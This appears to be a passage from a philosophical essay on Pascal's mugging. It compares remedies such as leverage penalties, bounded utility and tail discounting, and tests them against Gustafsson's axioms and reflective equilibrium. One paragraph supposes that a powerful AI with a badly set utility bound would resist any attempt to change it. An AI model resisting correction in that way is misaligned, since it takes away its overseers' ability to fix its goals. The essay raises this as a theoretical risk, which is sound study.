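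This is a plausible reason to resist threats, but it doesn't extend to the rest of the problem. Bostrom's mugger promises happy days. An AI that wanted unlimited paperclips would likewise welcome a mugger who promised paperclips, so it would have no reason to make itself immune to promises. It would also keep tapping the table, because there is nobody to deter in that case. Even when facing threats, the AI would have to consider the tiny chance that someone would carry one out anyway, and that chance could dominate its calculation. Miller and colleagues add that blackmail is hard to define, since a barista who won't hand over a latte until you pay $3.95 is also withholding something until you comply.

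They think an AI that is far more powerful than everyone else has no reason to change its goals, because it needn't care how others treat it. That makes the AI less likely to remove its utility bound, but it worsens the other danger Yudkowsky describes. If the designer set the bound too low, a powerful AI would keep it and resist any attempt to raise it.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a comment on Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), a post about AIXI's inability to think of itself as part of the world. He worried that an AI which modified itself in an ad hoc way would have no stable properties that anyone could specify, and that nobody could reliably add such properties later. Bensinger similarly doubted that a "clever band-aid" would fix AIXI. A patch might teach AIXI to avoid falling anvils, but AIXI would still need to understand everything else about its hardware. This supports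 Yudkowsky's preference for a sound design over a series of repairs, but it doesn't show that a ceiling or a prior chosen at the start must fail.

### What the axioms leave open

An agent that merely starts with an unusual prior isn't vulnerable to Gustafsson's money pumps. His four axioms constrain how preferences fit together but not how probable the mugger's story should be, so restricting the prior breaks none of them. An agent with a leverage penalty still maximizes expected utility, so it won't pay the dean for a job it already has or pay to lose the fund's cancellation clause.

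That is a real advantage over thresholds, but it is only weak support for built-in priors, because an agent that expects hell whenever it disobeys a foolish policy satisfies the same axioms. The axioms also don't distinguish a prior with a good argument behind it from one that a designer made up in response to a loss.

Changing the prior also doesn't change what the agent wants. An agent that valued years without limit would still accept all 50,000 trades if it knew that the devil's tickets were genuine and had exactly the stated chances. Savage's stronger axioms, which cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes, rule out unbounded utility whatever the prior. The leverage penalty works by making vast offers unbelievable, so it can't help an agent that has good reason to believe one.

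### Testing principles against cases

The complaint about the order of reasoning assumes that we have to settle our principles before we look at what they imply. Nelson Goodman thought justification runs in both directions. We change a rule if it leads to a conclusion we can't accept, and we give up a conclusion if it breaks a rule we aren't willing to change. John Rawls later called the state in which our rules and judgements agree reflective equilibrium. On this view, it is legitimate to revise a theory because it implies that you should pay the mugger.

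Yudkowsky's argument depends on a judgement of this kind. In *Pascal's Mugging*, he notices that calling Solomonoff's answer unreasonable means that his own mind doesn't work by Solomonoff's rules, and asks what he is "comparing Solomonoff's answer to". He wonders whether he instinctively resists arguments that anyone could make, dislikes plans that will probably lose, or ignores very small probabilities. He writes that formalizing the standard he was using might give him an answer.

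These guesses lead to different rules, and other cases can help us choose between them. An instinct against exploitation explains why you shouldn't pay the mugger but not why you shouldn't tap the table, since nobody profits from that. A dislike of plans that will probably lose would stop you insuring your house. Dropping small probabilities could stop you voting. Suppose you have a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth £100 to each of 50 million people. Your vote is then worth £500 to them in expectation, but an agent that drops probabilities below one in a million would ignore that chance. The leverage penalty allows you to vote, because ordinary evidence about elections easily overcomes a penalty of 1 in 50 million.

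A rule that gets these other cases right gains the kind of support Lakatos wanted, even if someone invented it to stop the mugging. The leverage penalty does well on voting and badly on the physicist's equations. A ceiling does well on the equations but can make distant history affect how much the agent cares about poverty today.

Our judgements could also be wrong, as Wilkinson argued using the example of jurors who misjudged fingerprint evidence. But our judgement that we should refuse the mugger is much firmer than any general view about small probabilities, and it seems reasonable to trust it more than the claim that utility has no upper limit. Reflective equilibrium can't settle the matter for everyone, since Jim, the anti-inductive gambler, might make his own rules and judgements agree.

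### How the remedies compare

The table covers the main remedies, a bare rule against paying, and the option of leaving the agent unpatched. "Axioms given up" refers to Gustafsson's four axioms unless otherwise noted.

| Remedy | Independent support | Axioms given up | Likely to survive self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage penalty | Good in finite worlds, from the counting argument | None | Yes, unless strong evidence makes the agent rethink its prior |
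| Speed prior | Weak, since it assumes a machine with limited resources | None | Yes |
| Bell curve for the value of actions | Some, from experience of ordinary actions | None, if the agent's other probabilities agree with it | Doubtful if they don't |
| Bounded utility | Good, from Savage's axioms | None, even with infinitely many outcomes | Yes |
| Tail discounting | Weak, from the limits of measurement | Independence and continuity | Doubtful, since the agent would want to bind its later self |
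| Rule against paying muggers | None | None in its preferences, but it acts against them | No |
| No patch, with unbounded utility | Some, from the step-by-step and volcano arguments | None of the four, but it violates the infinite principle | Uncertain, since the agent might change to deter threats |

The reasons for adopting a rule don't always justify the numbers in it. A designer who adopts a ceiling or a threshold has to choose its value separately. The counting argument for the leverage penalty justifies both the rule and its factor of 1/N, but it doesn't determine what to count.
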